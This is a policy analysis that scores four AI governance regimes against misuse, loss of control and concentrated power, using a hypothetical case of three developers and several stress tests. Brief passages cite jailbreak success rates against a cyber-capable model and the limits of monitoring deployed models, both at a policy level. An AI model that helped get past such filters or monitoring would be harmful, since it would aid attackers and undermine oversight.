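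The cyber ability and the six-month delay in this case are both realistic. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's model, with its safeguards off, solved the hardest simulated network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range for how far open models lag behind the frontier, and Cedar's six-month delay falls within it.

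Each regime needs a definite form:

- Closed development: Alder has no duties specific to AI.
- Licence: Alder needs a permit to train a frontier model, to use it internally for anything except tests, and to release it. It already has the training permit. The authority has three months to decide on the rest.
- Voluntary agreement: Alder and Birch have promised to give government testers 30 days' early access, and not to release a model if its risk exceeds limits they set themselves. Cedar has promised nothing.
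- Public-weight requirement: a developer must publish a model's weights on the day it first sells access, however dangerous the model is.

### From January to July

Under closed development, Alder's chief executive can use the model in January to write code for its successor without telling anyone. A careful chief executive would offer it to banks and power companies in February so that they could repair their systems, then open it to other customers in March with filters in place. A careless one would skip the early access for banks and power companies.

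OpenAI was careful with Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, and that it was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level and judged the new safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers. But OpenAI was following a published safety framework, which a purely closed developer wouldn't need to have. It also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself.

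Under the voluntary agreement, government testers spend January examining Alder's model and find that one trick in ten gets past its filters. They can warn Alder but can't block the release. Alder fixes the worst faults, decides that the remaining risk is within its own limits, and releases the model in March, a month before Birch is ready.

Officials might still intervene. In June 2026 they approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one, which The Next Web (2026) called the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list. Yet when the restrictions ended in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

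Under central licensing, Alder applies in January. The authority's testers find the same faults, and Alder has to fix them before it can sell general access in April. It can't use the model to build a successor in the meantime. Birch applies in April and gets its answer in July, when Cedar publishes, so Birch has no head start over Cedar. Alder and Birch will both press the authority to hurry.

Under the public-weight requirement, Alder can sell access in March and publish the weights the same day. Birch, Cedar and attackers then all have the model four months before Cedar would have built one. Or Alder can keep the model off the market and use it privately, but only until Birch starts selling in April and has to publish its own.

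Cedar publishes by July under every regime. For misuse, the regimes therefore differ mainly in how long defenders have to prepare:

| Regime | Defenders get access | Attackers can download an equal model | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | February, if Alder chooses | July | 5 months |
| Voluntary agreement | February | July | 5 months |
| Licence with early access for defenders | February | July | 5 months |
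| Licence without early access | April | July | 3 months |
| Public-weight requirement | March | March | None |

A badly drafted licence could therefore leave defenders worse off than they would be with a careful company and no licence. The table covers only cases where nobody steals the weights or defeats the filters first.

### Who decides

| Decision | Closed development | Licence | Voluntary agreement | Public-weight requirement |
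|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training a successor | Alder's chief executive | The chief executive, if the authority agrees | The chief executive, within limits Alder sets | The chief executive |
| Inspect | Alder and its guests | Alder, the authority and approved testers | Alder, and the government for 30 days | Anyone with the hardware, after publication |
| Release | The chief executive | The chief executive, if the authority agrees | The chief executive | The chief executive picks the date and must then publish |
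| Set conditions of use | Alder | The authority sets a minimum and Alder may add to it | Alder | Whoever runs a copy, within the law |
| Modify | Alder | Alder, with permission for major changes | Alder | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Withdraw | Alder | Alder or the authority | Alder | Nobody |
| Take the profit | Alder's shareholders | Alder's shareholders | Alder's shareholders | Anyone who sells access |
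| Settle cases the rules don't cover | The chief executive | The authority or Alder, depending on the licence's wording | The chief executive | Whoever runs a copy |
| Change the rules | Alder's board | The legislature, and the authority within limits | Alder, for its own framework | The legislature, for models still private |

Nobody in this table can delay the publication of Cedar's model by a day.

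### Five stress tests

**Stolen weights.** Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights in February. Under closed development, Alder may not notice the theft, and no AI law requires it to report the theft if it does. The voluntary agreement covers testing and release but not theft, although many real voluntary commitments mention security. A licensing authority can inspect Alder's defences beforehand and require a report within hours, but if it keeps its own copy of the weights for testing, thieves have a second target. Under the public-weight requirement, the thief gets the weights only a month before the public does.

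None of the four regimes helps much once a state has stolen a model's weights, so a regime meant to deal with such theft has to prevent it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

**A flaw found after release.** In May a researcher finds a prompt that makes Alder's model attack real networks. Alder can repair the model on its own servers within hours, and under closed development it can also keep the flaw secret. A licensing authority could suspend the model, but it needs to decide how serious a flaw must be to justify suspension. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking help. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance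 of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time, so OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and monitors accounts. An authority that suspended a model over any bypass would have to suspend every model. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument when it lost Fable 5.

Under central licensing, a repair may have to wait for approval. Rost describes how the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance which changes they may make and which will trigger a new review. An AI licence could approve tighter filters in the same way. Under the public-weight requirement, anyone can repair their own copy, but attackers will keep using the faulty version.

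**A chief executive who seeks political power.** From January to March, only Alder has the model, and its chief executive could use it to read opponents' email. Under closed development, only colleagues could stop this. The voluntary agreement adds testers, but they examine the model, not how the chief executive uses it. A licence that covers internal use lets the authority demand the logs, but the chief executive could prevent this by bribing the authority's head with a share of the findings. The public-weight requirement applies only from the first sale, so it doesn't help while the chief executive keeps the model private. After Birch publishes its model in April, however, the targets can use an equally capable model to find the holes in their own systems.

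**A government that seeks power.** This is the threat that licensing handles worst. A president could refuse Birch a permit on a technical pretext and tell Alder that its own permit depends on helping to monitor the opposition. Under closed development, a company can refuse such demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and take the consequences. Under a voluntary scheme, officials can apply much the same pressure, and without a formal refusal a company may find it hard to appeal. Publishing the weights protects the opposition best because journalists and parties get the same model as the government, although the government will have far more chips.

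**A foreign developer that ignores the rules.** Cedar publishes its model with safeguards as weak as Kimi K3.1 Pro's, or with none. Defenders who used their five months well will suffer least. The public-weight requirement does worst here because Cedar has been able to build on Alder's weights since March. Alder has in effect funded part of Cedar's research, and Cedar may be ahead by July.

### The scores

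The scores below run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). They are illustrative judgments about how each regime would probably work in practice, and another assessor could reasonably differ by two points on many of them.

| Criterion | Closed development | Licence | Voluntary agreement | Public-weight requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of catastrophic misuse | 4: filters and bans, but no minimum security | 6: outsiders check security and filters before sale | 5: outsiders test the filters but can't insist | 1: attackers get the model in March |
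| Prevention of loss of control | 3: only colleagues watch internal use | 5: the authority can stop internal use, but its tests are weak | 4: testers can warn Alder but can't stop it | 2: many can study it, but nobody can stop every copy |
| Prevention of concentrated power | 3: one executive has sole use for three months | 4: the authority watches Alder but may abuse its veto | 3: the promise hardly limits the chief executive | 6: many have the model, but few have the chips |
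| Reversibility of mistakes | 7: Alder can switch the model off | 7: the authority can too, but a bad law lasts | 7: Alder can switch the model off | 1: nobody can recall a copy |
| Legitimacy | 2: the public has no say | 6: legislators set the rules and courts review them | 3: the promises are public but the decisions are private | 5: legislators set the rule, but nobody can contest a release |
| Spread of benefits | 5: customers get access on Alder's terms | 4: customers wait longer and have fewer suppliers | 5: customers get access on Alder's terms | 8: anyone can adapt it, and sellers compete on price |
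| Resistance to competitive pressure (not in the total) | 2: nothing offsets the gain from haste | 6: a refusal can cost more than a delay | 3: only reputation is at stake | 3: there is less to win but no penalty |
| Enforceability (not in the total) | 1: there is no duty to enforce | 6: sales are visible, internal use less so | 2: a breach has no set penalty | 5: sales are visible, but the right weights are harder to check |
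| Feasibility within two years (a probability) | 100%: it needs no new law | 40%: bills exist but none has passed | 90%: much of it exists already | 5%: it has no major backer |

The totals leave out competitive pressure and enforceability to avoid double counting. Feasibility is the chance that the regime will be in place for a similar model in two years. A law started now could not take effect in time to cover Alder's current model.

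The totals use two sets of weights. The disaster weights suit someone who mainly fears misuse and loss of control, and the tyranny weights suit someone who mainly fears a seizure of power.

| Criterion | Disaster weights | Tyranny weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 25% | 10% |
| Concentrated power | 10% | 35% |
| Reversibility | 20% | 5% |
| Legitimacy | 5% | 20% |
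| Benefits | 10% | 20% |

The floor is a score of at least 3 on each of the three dangers.

| Regime | Total, disaster weights | Total, tyranny weights | Reaches the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 5.55 | 4.85 | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement | 4.85 | 3.90 | Yes |
| Closed development | 4.25 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Public-weight requirement | 2.65 | 5.05 | No |

### What flips and what holds

The public-weight requirement moves from last place to first when the scoring weights change from the disaster set to the tyranny set. But it wins by only 0.20, and if it scored 5 instead of 6 on concentrated power, the licence would win under both sets. An assessor would have to move about 94% of the way from the disaster weights to the tyranny weights before the requirement took the lead. The floor rules it out anyway, which leaves the licence first whichever weights one uses.

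The other three keep the same order throughout. The voluntary agreement cannot rank below closed development on these scores, because it does at least as well on every criterion. That would change if voluntary promises delayed a law, a possibility the scores don't include.

A stricter floor makes a big difference. At 4, only the licence survives, with no margin on concentrated power. At 5, nothing does.

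The result depends most on the assumption that the licensing authority is competent and reasonably honest. If the authority is instead short of experts and does what the president wants, licensing's scores fall to 4 on misuse, 3 on loss of control, 1 on concentrated power and 2 on legitimacy. Its totals drop to 3.95 and 2.60, which puts it third under the disaster weights and last under the tyranny weights, and it does not meet the floor. A bad government would also hurt the other regimes, but lowering the concentrated-power scores of closed development and the voluntary agreement by one point each doesn't change these rankings.

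A good authority is a lot to assume. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Even the FDA, the strongest regulator in Rost's study, has lost about 15% of its workforce, which raises doubts about its capacity to review new devices.

If Cedar had published an equal model in January, attackers would have the ability whatever Alder's country did, so all four regimes might score 2 on misuse. Neither ranking would then change, though the licence's lead over the public-weight requirement under the disaster weights would shrink from 2.90 to 1.40. But all four regimes would fail the floor, because no domestic rule could prevent the misuse.

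The best regime may not be the best one to campaign for, because some regimes are harder to achieve. If a failed campaign leaves the voluntary agreement in place, then under the tyranny weights, campaigning for the public-weight requirement has an expected value of 0.05 × 5.05 + 0.95 × 3.90, or 3.96. Campaigning for the licence has an expected value of 0.40 × 4.85 + 0.60 × 3.90, or 4.28. Someone who ranks publication first but can campaign for only one regime would therefore do better to campaign for the licence.

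### Which regimes work together

| Pair | Do they fit? |
|---|---|
| Licence and closed development | Yes. The authority can suspend the model because Alder holds the only copies |
| Licence and voluntary agreement | Yes, if early tests help to write the law; no, if promises replace it |
| Licence and public-weight requirement | Not for the same model at the same time, but a threshold or a delay can separate them |
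| Closed development and voluntary agreement | Yes, though the promise adds little |
| Closed development and public-weight requirement | No, except before the duty to publish begins |
| Voluntary agreement and public-weight requirement | Badly. Alder couldn't sell the model and still keep a promise to withhold dangerous weights |

Three combinations look more promising than most. The same illustrative scoring gives:

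| Combination | Misuse | Loss of control | Power | Reversibility | Legitimacy | Benefits | Disaster total | Tyranny total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence above a capability threshold, free publication below | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.65 | 5.55 |
| Licensed testing, then publication after a year | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.95 | 5.20 |
| Voluntary testing for two years, then two years of licensing | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.20 | 4.38 |

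Requiring a licence above a capability threshold and allowing free publication below it scores higher than any one regime alone under both sets of weights, though only by 0.10 under the disaster weights. This resembles the tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues, who would let a developer publish model weights when it has credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Alder would need a licence for its new model but could freely publish a large model that had no dangerous skills. The authority would have fewer cases to examine and fewer companies to threaten.

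Capability is hard to measure. Ansari points out that a model can make up for less training by doing more work when it runs, such as by trying a problem many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. A threshold based on training would let Alder publish such a model freely. The authority should therefore test models with the best available tools and ample computing power, and leave a margin for error, because it can't undo a publication it wrongly allowed.

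**Delayed publication.** If Alder starts selling in April and publishes a year later, Cedar's equal model will already have been public for nine months, so Alder's weights will add little to the danger. That suggests tying the delay to the measured gap with foreign open models rather than to a fixed date. If Cedar fell behind, the authority could extend the delay. But an authority that can postpone publication indefinitely can also nullify the duty to publish. And because Alder still has its newest model to itself, combining a licence with delayed publication limits concentrated power no better than a licence alone.

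**Voluntary tests that become law** are the only combination that could affect Alder's present model, because testing can begin at once. But if companies know that failing a test will later have consequences, they have a reason to make the early tests easy. The totals hold only if the law is certain to pass. If it has a 40% chance of passing, they fall to 4.99 and 4.09, not much above the voluntary agreement alone. The American scheme has no date for becoming law, so Congress would have to set one.

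All three combinations rely on the company and the authority catching each other's mistakes. If each had an independent 20% chance of letting a dangerous release through, both would fail 4% of the time. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that developers and governments may weaken together, because companies under competitive pressure also lobby for weaker rules. If the authority's chance of failing rose to 60% whenever the company failed, both would fail 12% of the time.

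### Do other comparisons agree?

No published comparison covers exactly these four regimes, but several deal with the same trade-offs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risks of four scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
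| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light regulation resembles closed development with voluntary promises, and its high risk ratings for misuse and loss of control fit the low scores above. Barnett and Scher also expect it to lead to the open release of highly capable models, which they think would drastically increase the danger from malicious users. The government project goes well beyond a licence because the state would build the AI itself. But both reduce the risk of misuse compared with light regulation while raising the risk of a lasting bad regime, which is why the licence depends so heavily on a good authority.

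If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the halt totals 5, the sabotage scenario 8, and the other two 10 each. The halt leads partly because the table leaves out feasibility, although Barnett and Scher list difficulty as one of the halt's drawbacks. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards losing control of superintelligence as the default outcome.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) criticizes lifting all restraints, relying on a voluntary halt and creating a government-led monopoly. The halt would need every great power to stand down together, and the paper's objection to it is similar to Alder's problem with Cedar. CFG, the think tank behind the tiered approach to open weights, sorts five possible futures by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

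Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* disagrees most clearly with the disaster weights. It finds the overall effect of merging Western efforts into one project very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. It also doesn't assume that one project would be more secure, since a single project would have fewer systems to protect but might provoke larger attacks. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than campaigning for centralisation. The Alder scores partly support that advice. Replacing a good authority with a bad one lowers the licence's score by 1.60 or 2.25 points, depending on the weights, while a licence under a good authority and the voluntary agreement differ by only 0.70 or 0.95.
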